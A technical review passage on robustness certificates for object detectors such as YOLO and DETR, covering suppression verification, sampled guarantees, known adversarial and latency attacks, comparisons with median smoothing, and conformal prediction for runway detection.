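An empty safe set does not prove that the object can disappear. The definition excludes box A whenever box B could outscore it, even if box C would always delete B first. It also requires a single box to detect the object in every possible output. If one box detects a pedestrian in the darker half of a brightness range and a neighbouring box detects her in the brighter half, she never disappears, but neither box is safe.

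### Turning the check into a solver problem

Liu and colleagues give each raw output number a variable restricted to its range and pass the problem to the optimiser Gurobi. The edges of a box are simple sums of these variables, but the width of the region that two boxes share needs a maximum, because it is zero when they do not meet. To express v = max(0, E), they add a variable b that can only be 0 or 1, along with a large constant M:

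v ≥ E, v ≥ 0, v ≤ E + Mb, v ≤ M(1 − b).

The constraints force v = E when b = 0 and v = 0 when b = 1. Areas are products of two variables, so the whole problem is a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program.

IoU also involves a division, which the method avoids by using binary search to find the lowest possible IoU. To test whether IoU can fall below a value t, the solver minimises the shared area minus t times the combined area. If the result is negative, IoU can fall below t. The search halves the interval of possible values until it is at most 0.00001 wide, which takes 17 rounds.

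For a 640-by-640-pixel input, Liu and colleagues count 25,200 candidates, which would make about 635 million ordered pairs. Most candidates can never have the right class or a high enough score, so the program discards them before it calls the solver. Checking one object then takes 4.9 seconds on average.

### Comparisons missing from the printed algorithm

The algorithm in the paper's appendix does not test every box that the definition requires. It sorts the remaining candidates into those certain to have the right class and those that might have it, then compares each box in the first group only with boxes in the second. In the opening example, A and B are both in the first group, so the algorithm does not compare them. The second group is empty, so τ₂ for A stays at its starting value of 1. The algorithm would therefore return a guaranteed IoU of 0.8 for a pedestrian the detector can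 miss.

The algorithm has two further gaps. First, a box that might be a pedestrian or a bicycle keeps its full τ₁, although the definition sets it to zero, so the box can count as safe. Second, the algorithm uses the same confidence test to find safe boxes, which must be certain to pass the threshold, and boxes that could delete them, which need only be able to pass it. Testing the lowest possible score misses some boxes that could delete a safe one, while testing the highest accepts boxes that might fall below the threshold.

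The algorithm also departs from the definition by checking separately whether B can outscore A, overlap A and be poorly placed. It therefore treats B as a threat even if the three never happen together. This can lose some valid certificates but cannot create a false one.

The definition and its proof remain valid, and the code behind the experiments may include the missing comparisons. Nearly all the certified detections held up in tests with a million random perturbations per object, but this is inconclusive because swaps like the one between A and B could be rare under random noise. A corrected version would compare each candidate with every box that might have the right class and pass the threshold. It could certify fewer detections, since a real object usually has many overlapping candidates of its own class.

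### Wrong classes and false appearances

One good final box is enough to rule out disappearance, but ruling out a wrong class or a false appearance requires every final box to be acceptable. The second requirement makes suppression easier to handle, because suppression only removes boxes. If every candidate that can pass the confidence threshold is acceptable, every final box is too, so the method of Liu and colleagues doesn't need to work out which boxes delete which.

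For wrong classes, the check computes the *highest* possible IoU between the pedestrian's true box and each candidate that might pass the threshold and might be labeled as something else. If all these values are below 0.5, no final box can give her the wrong label. The check covers one object at a time, so an image with five objects needs five checks.

To check for false appearances, the method finds the lowest IoU between each candidate that might pass the threshold and each real object. For each candidate, the largest of these values must be at least 0.5. The printed version also returns 0 for candidates that can never pass, so the final comparison has to exclude them. A box that slides from one pedestrian to an overlapping neighbour can fail this check even if it always covers one of them well, because its lowest IoU with each is small.

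Ignoring suppression is safe here, but it can mean rejecting images that are robust. In the last row of the table, A always suppresses B, so the detector never reports B. The false-appearance check still rejects the image because B passes the confidence threshold with an IoU of only 0.4. In practice, few certificates may be lost this way. Liu and colleagues certified 92% of the detections that were robust under uniform random noise, although they tested only ten COCO images.

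### Attacks that target suppression

*Daedalus* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019) attacks suppression by shrinking boxes until they no longer overlap. Two candidates 80 pixels wide with centres 10 pixels apart have an IoU of 0.78, so suppression deletes one of them. If both shrink to 8 pixels wide, they no longer touch and both survive. The attack also raises the confidence scores so that the tiny boxes pass the threshold.

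In Wang and colleagues' setting, YOLOv3 proposes 10,647 candidate boxes, so minimising the IoU of every pair takes a lot of computation. They therefore also tried an objective that only shrinks boxes, without comparing them. At its strongest, the attack raised the share of false detections to 99.9% and cut mean average precision to zero, and it also worked from printed posters. A certificate against disappearance does not rule out these false detections, but a certificate against false appearance does within its perturbation set, because a tiny box has a tiny IoU with any ordinary object.

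Other attacks try to slow the detector down. If no box deletes another, n candidates require n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, so 25,000 candidates require about 312 million. *Overload* (2023) notes that suppression takes negligible time for clean images on powerful graphics processors, but that the time matters on small devices. According to *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the Overload attack can make a single image take ten times as long to process. The same paper describes an attack called Groundswell that raised the number of candidates from 101 to about 19,000. Total processing time rose much less, from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds, because suppression is only part of the processing.

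EVADE, a re-test that Gu and colleagues review, found four published attacks less practical than they had seemed. The attacks did not transfer between YOLO versions, and on a GPU, even the largest number of candidates an attack could reach would not exceed a time budget of 100 to 500 milliseconds. On a CPU, YOLOv5 could pass up to 25,000 candidates to suppression, causing a delay of 2 seconds, while YOLOv8's limit of 8,000 kept the delay below half a second. The failure to transfer matters less for certificates, which normally assume that the attacker knows the model.

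### Limits on the number of boxes and the delay

None of the detector certificates described so far limits the delay. Certified precision, as Chiang and colleagues define it, relies on an upper limit on the number of final boxes, but that limit applies to the smoothed detector and counts only the boxes left after suppression. The amount of work depends on the number of boxes that enter suppression, which could be far larger.

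Score bounds could provide an upper limit on the number of comparisons in non-maximum suppression. A verifier would count the candidates whose highest possible score reaches the confidence threshold. If only 200 can reach it, suppression makes at most 19,900 comparisons under any perturbation in the set. No published detector certificate appears to include this count, and converting it to a time limit would also require a timing analysis of the hardware.

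A fixed cap on the number of candidates is simpler and holds for every image, but only if it is applied before suppression. Gu and colleagues explain that the widely used Ultralytics software keeps at most 300 final boxes by default, but applies this cap after suppression has processed all the candidates. The cap therefore limits how many boxes reach the next stage, such as a tracker that follows objects from frame to frame, but doesn't reduce the work of suppression. The software also has an earlier cap of 30,000 candidates, which is more than YOLOv5 or YOLOv8 can supply.

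With a lower cap, the detector could also lose the pedestrian if enough false boxes with high scores pushed hers off the list. The second rule of Liu and colleagues does not cover this case, because a box that the cap removes need not overlap any final box. A proof for a capped detector would need another condition, for example that the number of candidates passing the confidence threshold is always below the cap.

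Training can also reduce the delay, but it does not guarantee a limit. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) trains detectors on attacked images, and Gu and colleagues report that this raised the frame rate under attack from 13 to 43 per second on a small onboard computer.

### Detectors that replace suppression

One alternative is to merge overlapping boxes instead of deleting them. *Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems* (2020) proposes this for a vehicle's critical area and calls it non-max-inclusion. The final box encloses the top-scoring box and the boxes that overlap it. For A and B, the method returns a box the size of A whichever scores higher, so the swap no longer changes the final box. However, merged boxes can grow too large. If a false box starts 70 pixels to the pedestrian's left and ends where A ends, the merged box still covers 80% of her, but its IoU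 with her true box is only 0.47.

Other detectors learn to produce one box per object. DETR (Detection Transformer) and its relatives do this with a fixed number of prediction slots, and training matches each object to one slot. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) attacked RT-DETR, a fast version with 300 slots, along with YOLOv10 and YOLO26. The detectors' running time stayed within 1% of normal because they do the same computation for every image, but the extra boxes slowed the tracker that received their output. With pixel changes of up to 8/255, the total time with one common tracker rose by 9% to 47%, and no frame missed its 33-millisecond deadline. At 32/255, the worst combination took 13.5 times as long and missed every deadline.

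RT-DETR's design guarantees at most 300 boxes for any image, but this limit is too loose to be useful to a driver, since it allows 300 false pedestrians in a street scene. A certificate against disappearance would be simpler for RT-DETR than for an ordinary YOLO detector. With no suppression, B cannot delete A, so τ₂ is always 1 and only A's own score, class and position matter. But nothing outside the network removes duplicates, so proving that B does not appear as an extra box requires bounds on the network itself. An object may also switch slots under perturbation, so that no single slot holds it throughout.

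As of December 2026, no published robustness certificate for a DETR-type detector appears to exist. Attention layers hinder bound propagation, but the median smoothing method of Chiang and colleagues and the sampling method of Liu and colleagues need only the detector's outputs. Both groups tested their methods only on detectors that use suppression.

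## Sampled guarantees for full-size YOLO detectors

Liu and colleagues' suppression check requires a range for every number in the network's raw output. Bound propagation can prove these ranges only for networks much smaller than a full-size YOLO detector, which takes 1,228,800 input values for a 640-by-640-pixel colour image.

Liu and colleagues certify full-size YOLO detectors by running them on randomly perturbed images and measuring how much the outputs change. This method requires no access to the network's internals, but the resulting guarantee covers most random perturbations, not all of them.

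### Measuring how far the outputs move

The method estimates the ranges in two rounds. In the first, it runs the network on 30,000 random perturbations of the image and records the largest change in each output number. In the second, it draws 5,000 new perturbations, divides each output's change by its recorded maximum, and multiplies every range by the largest resulting ratio.

Suppose that in the first round the right edge of the pedestrian's box moves by at most 2 pixels and its score by at most 0.05. In the second round, the edge moves by up to 2.2 pixels and the score by up to 0.06, which gives ratios of 1.1 and 1.2. If 1.2 is the highest ratio for any output, the ranges become ±2.4 pixels for the edge and ±0.06 for the score.

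The guarantee depends only on the second round. Let α be the share of random perturbations that may push some output outside its range, and β the probability that unlucky sampling makes the guarantee false. The second round needs at least

N = 2 ln(1/β)/α + 2 + 2 ln(2/α)/α

perturbations. With α = β = 0.0099, the three terms are about 932, 2 and 1,072, so 2,007 perturbations are enough.

The formula does not depend on the number of outputs, which exceeds two million (25,200 candidates with 85 numbers each), because each perturbation contributes only its largest ratio to the second round. The estimate fails only if all N fresh perturbations miss the most extreme 0.99% of ratios. The probability of this is 0.9901^N, which falls below 0.0099 at 464 perturbations, so the formula is conservative. The first round affects only how tight the ranges are. If it is too short, one output with an unusually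 large movement in the second round can widen the ranges of all the others.

The guarantee needs both α and β because samples cannot establish the harmful share with certainty. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) states that samples cannot verify an upper bound on that share, but that it is possible to compute a bound with a small, stated probability of being wrong.

### Removing outputs the network is unlikely to produce

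The ranges treat each output separately, so they include combinations that the network may never produce. When the solver finds a combination in which the detector misses the pedestrian, the method estimates its distance from the network's real outputs, removes a ball around that combination, and repeats the suppression check.

The distance to the nearest sampled output would be a poor estimate. With two million output numbers, even two outputs that the network does produce can be far apart. Liu and colleagues therefore measure how far apart real outputs normally are. For each of 3,000 sampled outputs, they find the nearest and furthest of ten others, at distances B and A, and compute B/(A − B). The largest result is C. They then draw 2,000 fresh samples, find the nearest and furthest distances from the suspect output, B′ and A′, and remove a ball of radius

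(B′ − C(A′ − B′)) / (1 + 2C),

or nothing if this is negative.

Suppose C is 4. A real output whose nearest and furthest neighbours are at distances of 8 and 10 gets a radius of (8 − 4 × 2)/9 = 0, so the method removes nothing around it. A suspect output whose neighbours are at distances of 50 to 52 gets a radius of 42/9 (about 4.7), less than a tenth of the distance to its nearest neighbour. Liu and colleagues prove that, with these sample sizes, the ball contains at most a fraction α of the network's random outputs. The probability that this guarantee fails is just under 0.01.

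One removal raised the guaranteed IoU by an average of 0.08 to 0.17, depending on the model and noise level. Each further removal adds another α to the uncovered share and about another β to the chance of error. Five removals would reduce both the covered share and the confidence from 98% to 94%. Liu and colleagues found that the first removal brought the largest gain, so they stopped at one.

The method labels an object "unsafe" if it still fails the check. This means only that the method could not certify the object, because the network may never produce the suspect output.

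### How 37,000 samples support the 98% claim

The two rounds and the removal step use 30,000 + 5,000 + 2,000 = 37,000 samples per object. Calculating C reuses 33,000 samples from the first two rounds. This is valid because the proof only adds up the failure probabilities, as with median smoothing.

Up to 0.99% of perturbations may fall outside the ranges and another 0.99% inside the removed ball, which leaves at least 98.02% covered. The failure probabilities of the two steps add up to 1.99%. A certificate therefore means, with 98% confidence, that the detector finds the object under at least 98% of random perturbations.

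Liu and colleagues compare this sample count with those of two older sampling methods. DeepPAC, which approximates the network's local behaviour with linear equations, would need about 123 million samples for the same guarantee. The other method, which they call RCP, comes from control engineering and would need 11.6 million.

The guarantee concerns one number per perturbation, the best IoU among the final boxes of the right class, but the RCP figure assumes a separate IoU bound for each of the 25,200 candidates. The same formula requires only 854 samples when applied to that one number. A simpler test is to run the whole detector on random perturbations and check whether it finds the pedestrian each time. If it succeeds on all of 194 samples, we can be 98% confident that at least 98% of random perturbations are harmless, because 0.98 to the power of 194 is just below 0.02. This test includes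 suppression automatically and needs no solver.

Before any removal, the longer method gives ranges that contain every output for at least 99% of perturbations. Any number of conditions proved for those ranges therefore hold simultaneously, including the detection of all five pedestrians in a street scene, with no loss of confidence. An engineer can also choose the conditions after sampling. For a single object, however, the stated guarantee does not require 37,000 samples.

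### Results on eight YOLO models

Liu and colleagues tested eight models, from YOLOv3 to YOLO11, on 100 COCO images containing 527 objects. They changed each pixel value by a uniformly random amount of up to 1/255 or 2/255. To check the certificates, they ran a million further random perturbations per object and counted the object as robust if it kept a correct box under all of them. The table uses an IoU threshold of 0.5. The true positive rate is the share of robust objects that the method certified.

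| Model | Robust objects, 1/255 | Share of these certified | Certificates that held up | Robust objects, 2/255 | Share of these certified | Certificates that held up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 374 | 95.7% | 99.4% | 365 | 85.8% | 100% |
| YOLOv3-SPP | 364 | 95.6% | 100% | 356 | 87.4% | 100% |
| YOLOv5m | 354 | 96.0% | 98.6% | 344 | 92.4% | 99.7% |
| YOLOv5x | 387 | 94.8% | 99.7% | 372 | 90.6% | 99.7% |
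| YOLOv8m | 376 | 97.3% | 98.9% | 361 | 93.9% | 98.8% |
| YOLOv8x | 385 | 95.1% | 100% | 370 | 89.7% | 99.7% |
| YOLO11m | 363 | 95.0% | 98.6% | 346 | 93.1% | 99.4% |
| YOLO11x | 390 | 94.9% | 98.9% | 379 | 85.2% | 99.4% |

For YOLO11x at 1/255, these percentages correspond to 374 certified objects, four of which failed at least once in a million perturbations. Such a failure is consistent with the certificate, since the guarantee allows the detector to miss the object in up to 2% of perturbations.

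The check also gives a stronger guarantee than the certificate it tests. If the detector still finds an object under a million random perturbations, then with 98% confidence, at least 99.9996% of all such perturbations are harmless.

Doubling the noise reduced the number of robust objects by only 8 to 17 per model, so the models probably missed many of the non-robust objects even without noise. Liu and colleagues did not test larger noise because, they say, it makes the networks so fragile that a few samples are enough to find a failure.

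On a server with eight graphics cards, mean running times ranged from 43 seconds for YOLOv5m to 147 seconds for YOLO11x. RCP took 444 to 618 seconds with a million samples, which supports only an 86% guarantee. A smaller test used 40 images from the researchers' own autonomous vehicles and a third of the noise. Every certificate held up, and the mean time was 32 seconds.

They also tested certificates against false appearance for YOLO11x on ten COCO images. The method certified 92.3% of the robust detections under uniform and Gaussian noise and 85.7% under salt-and-pepper noise, which changes a few scattered pixel values by the full amount. All the certificates held, but the sample is tiny. 92.3% matches 12 out of 13, and if all 12 certificates held, the true success rate could still be as low as 78%.

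The comparison with median smoothing used YOLO11x on 50 COCO images, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1/765 or 2/765. At the lower noise level, 98% to 99% of certificates held for both methods. At the higher level, all of Liu and colleagues' certificates held, compared with 96% to 97% for median smoothing.

This is a poor test of median smoothing, because the certified l2 radius depends on the noise level, and 1/765 is about 190 times lower than the level in the original COCO experiments. With 2,000 samples, the largest radius the method could certify would be about 0.0033, which is too small to cover a change of one brightness step in a single colour value of one pixel.

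### What an attacker can still do

An attacker may easily find a harmful region by following the network's gradient, even if the region is too small for a million random samples to hit.

A deliberate attack can lower a box's score far more than random noise does, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the score of the pedestrian's box is a linear function of the 1,228,800 pixel values, with weights of equal size but mixed signs. Under uniform random noise, most of the changes cancel out. An attacker can choose the sign of each change so that all of them lower the score, by a total of 1,920 times the standard deviation under random noise. If that standard deviation is 0.0002, a million random samples will rarely lower a score of 0.60 by more than 0.001. The attacker can lower it by 0.38, to 0.22, below the confidence threshold of 0.25.

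*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) cites earlier work in which training with random perturbations made networks more robust to random noise but left them with almost no worst-case robustness.

Liu and colleagues attacked their detectors with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the image in the direction that most worsens the result while staying within the noise limit. At each of 20 steps, the attack targeted whichever box of the right class had the highest IoU with the object. They compared the lowest IoU the attack reached with the IoU their method guaranteed. The average gap was 0.42 to 0.53 at a threshold of 0.5, and 0.39 to 0.46 at a threshold of 0.7. The gaps for RCP were larger in every setting, which Liu and colleagues interpret as evidence that their own bounds are tighter.

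In a worst-case proof, the true minimum lies between the proven bound and the attack's result, so a smaller gap between them indicates a tighter bound. But a bound for random noise can lie above the attack's result. The attack has then broken the bound, and lowering the bound would shrink the gap without making the bound tighter.

The published gaps are absolute values, so they do not show whether the bounds are above or below the attack results. Liu and colleagues also do not report how many certified objects the attack made disappear. Some probably did, because every average gap at the 0.7 threshold is above 0.3. An object certified at that threshold has a guaranteed IoU of at least 0.7, so its gap could be at most 0.3 if the bound held under the attack.

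The averages may include uncertified objects, whose low bounds could also produce large gaps. But RCP's bounds should usually be higher, since they come from observed results without the extra widening. If the attack's results lay above the bounds, RCP's gap would therefore be smaller, but it is larger. A separate test of different threshold settings reports positive averages of 0.07 to 0.16 for a gap labelled as the bound minus the attack's result. The paper does not explain why these are so much smaller than the main figures. Counting the certified objects lost to PGD would settle the matter.

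### The dispute over soundness

Brückner and colleagues write that the method of Liu and colleagues "suffers from unsound robustness certificates, even for small models". They give no counterexample or experiment to support this.

If a certificate is supposed to mean that no perturbation in the set can hide the object, the method is unsound, because it can certify an object that an attacker can hide. Liu and colleagues make a narrower claim, which their theorem supports. They define their guarantee in terms of random perturbations, state that sampling cannot provide a deterministic guarantee, and list the reliance on an assumed distribution as a limitation.

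The phrase "even for small models" does not account for a variant in the appendix, in which Liu and colleagues replace the sampled distance in the removal step with a lower bound calculated from the weights of a small network. They apply it to a six-layer runway detector from Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues and describe the result as sound formal verification. The theorem for this variant states that the calculation gives the exact distance, but the proof first relaxes the ReLUs, so the calculation gives only a lower bound. A lower bound is enough, since it can only make the removed ball too small.

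Two details could make a certificate false even on the paper's own terms. One is the set of comparisons missing from the printed suppression check. The other is the radius of the removed ball. The method calculates it from all the output numbers, but the solver's version of the constraint may use only some of them. The paper does not say how it sets the radius in that case. If the radius stayed the same, the constraint would also remove outputs that match the suspect one in the numbers used but are far from it in the rest.

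The title *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* may also lead readers to expect protection against attacks. *Position*, a paper on the gap between certified robustness and security, warns of the risks when users expect too much from "guaranteed" robustness.

Checking the neighbourhood of each sample, as well as the sample itself, can narrow the gap between random and worst-case guarantees. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* does this for classifiers, and the number of samples it needs does not depend on the size of the input. Liu and colleagues suggest combining sampling with attacks in future work. For a full-size YOLO detector, proving a neighbourhood safe would be as hard as any other worst-case proof, so the local check would probably have to be an attack, which can miss harmful perturbations.

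### When random noise is the right model

Liu and colleagues say they are concerned with disturbances such as sensor noise, not attacks. They use Gaussian noise to represent camera sensor readout errors, uniform noise for rounding, and salt-and-pepper noise for transmission faults. These disturbances are not chosen to make the detector fail, so the share of harmful perturbations is a sensible measure of the risk.

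*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that worst-case robustness reduces ordinary performance and can require an arbitrarily large amount of training data. It also proves that, for some classes of problem, robustness to all but a small share of perturbations needs no more data than ordinary learning and barely reduces performance.

A certificate based on uniform noise provides almost no evidence about many natural changes, even small ones, because the noise changes each value independently and they do not. Brightening the whole image by 1/255, for example, is within the tested limit, but random noise will practically never produce it, since independent changes to more than a million values average out to almost zero. The same applies to changes that affect neighbouring pixels together, such as blur or a smear on the lens.

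The theorem holds for any distribution that engineers can sample independently, so they could use random brightness shifts or simulated rain instead. They would need to show that the distribution matches the conditions in which the detector will operate.

They would also have to decide whether 98% is enough. A camera recording 30 frames per second produces 1,800 a minute, and even if every frame had a certificate, the detector could still miss the pedestrian in an average of 36 of them. If the noise is independent from frame to frame, the misses will be scattered, and a tracker can fill in the gaps. But a faulty sensor can add the same pattern to every frame, and if that pattern is one of the harmful 2%, the detector may miss her for as long as the scene stays the same.

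## Which detection errors a certificate excludes

A certificate may prove that the detector will not miss the pedestrian in the street photograph without ruling out that it will report three people who are not there. The table's columns show, from left to right, how the methods of Chiang and colleagues, Brückner and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues handle the five detection errors. "Only counted" means that the method limits how many boxes could appear but does not rule out the error.

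| Error | Median smoothing | Bound propagation | Sampled guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disappearance | Excluded for an object with a certificate: its slot cannot become empty and its worst-case IoU is high enough | Excluded: every box that could score highest is correct | Excluded for at least 98% of random perturbations: one safe box ensures a correct final box |
| Wrong class | Excluded for the object's own box, whose label cannot change; only counted for extra boxes | Excluded for the top-scoring box; untouched for any others | Excluded, for the same 98%, if a separate class check passes; otherwise untouched |
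| Poor localisation | Excluded for the object's own box; only counted for extra boxes | Excluded for the top-scoring box; untouched for any others | Excluded, for the same 98%, if the false-appearance check passes; otherwise an extra, badly placed box may appear |
| False appearance | Only counted: every slot that might fill adds to the possible number of boxes | Untouched: the method ignores all boxes except the top-scoring one | Excluded, for the same 98%, if a separate check passes; otherwise untouched |
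| Duplicates | Only counted, in the same way as false appearances | Untouched: the method assumes that the detector reports one box | Untouched: no condition limits the number of correct boxes |

### Reading the table

Chiang and colleagues mark their certificates on photographs. Dotted lines show how far each box could move, and a red cross marks a box that could vanish or change its label. These marks apply only to boxes the smoothed detector already reports, so new boxes could still appear in a photograph without crosses. At an objectness threshold of 0.8, the certified precision of 29.73% means that up to 2.4 other boxes might appear, on average, for each guaranteed box. Some of these would be correct boxes without a certificate.

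For a single image, the count can prove that the detector will report no extra detections. If the image contains one pedestrian, her box has a certificate, and no perturbation can fill any other slot, the smoothed detector cannot report a false box, a second label or a duplicate. The published figures are totals over many images, so they do not show how often this happens.

The proofs of Brückner and colleagues concern a detector that reports only its top-scoring box. When they rule out disappearance, the result also holds for the same network with ordinary non-maximum suppression, which always keeps that box. Bound propagation can also prove less than the table shows. For example, the runway networks of Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues always output one box and no class, so a proof about them can only concern that box's position.

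The algorithm of Liu and colleagues returns "Safe" when it has ruled out disappearance, and it runs the class and false-appearance checks only on request. Liu and colleagues give no test results for the class check. An image that passes all three checks could still have duplicate boxes. Duplicates matter little for a car that brakes for any pedestrian's box, but they could cause errors in a system that counts or tracks people.

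Test reports often use other names for these errors. TOG, a set of attacks that Lébé and colleagues use, includes vanishing attacks (disappearance), mislabelling attacks (wrong class) and fabrication attacks (false appearance).

### Correct boxes and stable boxes

The perturbation set includes the original image, since a perturbation can have size zero. If the detector misses the pedestrian in the original image, it cannot have a certificate for her that uses her ground-truth box. Certification does not correct such errors, and they can account for most of the missing certificates. In the COCO experiments of Chiang and colleagues, at a threshold of 0.8, the smoothed detector missed about 89% of the objects without a certificate even when there was no attack.

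A certificate computed while a car is driving can only compare the detector's output on perturbed versions of an image with its output on the image it received, because the true boxes are not available. If the smoothed detector reports a pedestrian where there is only a lamp post, and the box appears in almost the same place on 1,990 of 2,000 noisy copies of the image, the method would certify that this box cannot vanish, move far or change its label. It would give the same certificate to a box around a real pedestrian, so the certificate cannot be used to tell whether the detection is correct.

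A certificate can also guarantee that the detector will keep missing an object. If no noisy copy of the image contains a box for a pedestrian in dark clothing, the method certifies that no small perturbation will make one appear. The same guarantee is useful when the road is empty, because it rules out false detections caused by small perturbations.

Labelled test images can show how often a stable box is also correct. At the same threshold of 0.8, about 8% of the smoothed detector's boxes on unattacked images were wrong. Chiang and colleagues do not say how many of those wrong boxes were stable. Checking stability would help flag errors in deployment if nearly all of them were unstable, but would give false reassurance if most were stable.

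Current methods are also far too slow to compute certificates on the road, so for now a certificate is evidence about the images tested in a laboratory.

### Changes outside the perturbation set

Suppose a parked van hides the lower half of the pedestrian's 100-by-100-pixel box. The van replaces 5,000 pixels, or 15,000 colour values. If each value changes by 100 brightness steps, the change has an l2 norm of 48, more than 130 times the radius of 0.36 that Chiang and colleagues certify. Each value also changes by 100 times the limit of 1/255, so a certificate for either the radius or the limit does not cover the half-hidden pedestrian.

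Adversarial patches fall outside these sets for the same reason, and defences such as *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) treat them as a separate threat. Certificates cover weather only partly. Brückner and colleagues certify changes in brightness, contrast and motion blur one at a time. These changes resemble some effects of dusk or a moving camera, but they do not reproduce rain, snow on the lens or glare from a low sun.

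A certificate covers only small changes to one particular image, so it cannot show that the detector would recognise an unfamiliar object. No small change turns a photograph of a pedestrian into one of an overturned lorry, so a certificate for the first photograph does not cover the second. Even the next frame from the same camera usually differs too much to be covered. If 1% of the values in a colour image of 640 by 640 pixels change by ten brightness steps between frames, the l2 distance between the frames is 4.3.

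### The detector in the certificate and the detector in the car

If engineers certify a smoothed detector but install the base detector because it runs faster, the certificate does not apply to the detector the car uses. Likewise, a proof about the base detector does not cover a smoothed version of it.

A proof for a network with average pooling does not cover the same design with max pooling. It also does not cover the network after retraining or compression, because these change the function the network computes. A new certificate may turn out the same, but someone has to compute it.

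A certificate also depends on settings outside the network, such as the confidence threshold, which Liu and colleagues assume is 0.25. Suppose their method shows that the pedestrian's only good box always scores between 0.30 and 0.60. If an engineer later raises the threshold to 0.40 to reduce false alarms, the detector may discard that box, and the certificate no longer applies.

### Why 0.36 and 1/255 are not rival figures

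A certificate for an l2 radius of 0.36 and one for changes of up to 1/255 per value can't be ranked by comparing those numbers, even though the second is about 90 times smaller. The l2 radius limits the combined size of the changes across the whole image, while the other limit applies to each value separately.

A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels has 640 × 640 × 3 = 1,228,800 values. If every value changes by 1/255, the l2 norm of the change is

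√1,228,800 × 1/255 ≈ 1,108.5/255 ≈ 4.35.

The set with the smaller radius allows a total change of up to twelve times the l2 radius of 0.36. But it allows any single value to change by only one brightness step, while the l2 set allows a change of 92. Each set therefore contains perturbations that the other excludes.

Converting one certificate into the other discards almost all of its strength. On this image, if every value can change, an l2 radius of 0.36 guarantees safety only up to 0.08 of a brightness step per value. A worst-case certificate for changes of up to 1/255 per value guarantees an l2 radius of only 0.0039, because a larger l2 change could push a single value past 1/255.

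Besides using a different norm, the sampled guarantee covers only a share of random perturbations, while the smoothing certificate covers every perturbation in its set. A typical random perturbation in the tests of Liu and colleagues has an l2 norm of about 2.5, seven times the smoothing radius, but its direction is random rather than chosen by an attacker.

A fair comparison would use the same detector task, images, perturbation set and detection error for both methods, and would report how much smoothing reduces accuracy. No pair of published figures for these two methods meets all of these conditions.

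### What 50 certified images show about the next one

Brückner and colleagues proved all 50 test images robust for several combinations of model and perturbation. This does not show that every similar image is robust. If a share p of such images would fail, the chance that 50 randomly chosen images all pass is (1 − p)⁵⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058.

None of the 50 images failed, so with 95% confidence, at most about 6% of similar images would fail. If one had failed, the limit would be 9.1%.

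Showing a lower failure rate takes many more images. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% fail, 299 images must all pass, and a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995. Verifying the larger YOLOv3-tiny model took an average of 191 seconds per image at a brightness strength of 0.1. At that rate, 299 images would take about 16 hours on one computer and 2,995 would take nearly a week. A safety study can run for that long, so larger samples than those in current papers are feasible at these network sizes.

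The 6% limit applies only to images like those in the runway samples, which contained only images that the detector already got right. Brückner and colleagues describe this selection as standard practice in verification research. If a detector were right on 90% of unperturbed images, a perfect result on 50 of those correctly detected images would guarantee correct, robust detection on only about 85% of all images. The remaining 15% would include the 10% that the detector originally got wrong.

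The runway images come from Google Earth and each shows a single runway, so the result also does not extend to a camera on a real aircraft or to an airport with parallel runways.

The formula also requires the images to be independent. Fifty consecutive frames of one landing share the same runway, weather and light, so they provide much less evidence than fifty separate landings. A vehicle manufacturer that sampled frames from a few drives would face the same problem.

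### Conformal prediction for new images

Conformal prediction shows how often a detector's boxes will be right on new images, which robustness certificates do not. It uses labelled images to set margins around the predicted coordinates. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies it to two YOLO models that find runways for a landing system. The system's corner-finding stage needs the whole runway inside the box.

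Suppose engineers have 999 labelled runways for calibration. For each one, they measure how far the true runway extends beyond the left edge of the predicted box, counting the distance as negative if the box extends past the runway. They sort the 999 distances from smallest to largest and use the 925th as the margin for the left edge. A new runway of the same kind will exceed that margin at most 7.5% of the time. They repeat this for the other three edges and extend every new box by the four margins. The four error rates add up to at most 30%, so the enlarged box contains the whole runway at least 70% of the time.

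Zouzou and colleagues used this 70% target. Their enlarged boxes contained the whole runway in 74% to 77% of cases, with average margins of 7 to 12 pixels per side. They also scored the detectors with a stricter version of average precision, which accepts a box only if it overlaps the runway enough and contains all of it. The original models scored 97% and 98% on ordinary average precision but only about 1% on the stricter version. Enlarging the boxes raised the stricter score to between 53% and 57%.

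A user can apply these margins to a new image without knowing the true box, and the guarantee concerns correctness rather than stability. But the 70% is an average over images, and the failure rate may be much higher for distant runways. The guarantee also assumes that new images resemble the calibration images, which an attacker can easily prevent. If the right margin is 10 pixels and an attack moves that edge 40 pixels inwards from its correct position, the enlarged box still cuts off 30 pixels of the runway.

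The method also pairs each true box with a predicted one, so it cannot enlarge a box that the detector never reported. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, address this by also adjusting the confidence threshold. They assign each calibration image a loss, such as 1 for an error and 0 for none, and choose the least cautious setting that satisfies

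(total calibration loss + 1)/(number of calibration images + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the new image. With 999 calibration images and a permitted average loss of α = 0.1, the total calibration loss can be at most 99. Andéol and colleagues extend this rule to set the confidence threshold first, then a margin for each box and a set of possible classes for each object. Their method starts after suppression, so lowering the threshold cannot restore a box that suppression deleted.

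This rule requires a loss that never rises as the predictions become more inclusive. It can limit missed objects but not false boxes, because a loss for false boxes would rise as a lower threshold let in more predictions. Andéol and colleagues point to a different statistical method that controlled precision and recall together in a medical detector.

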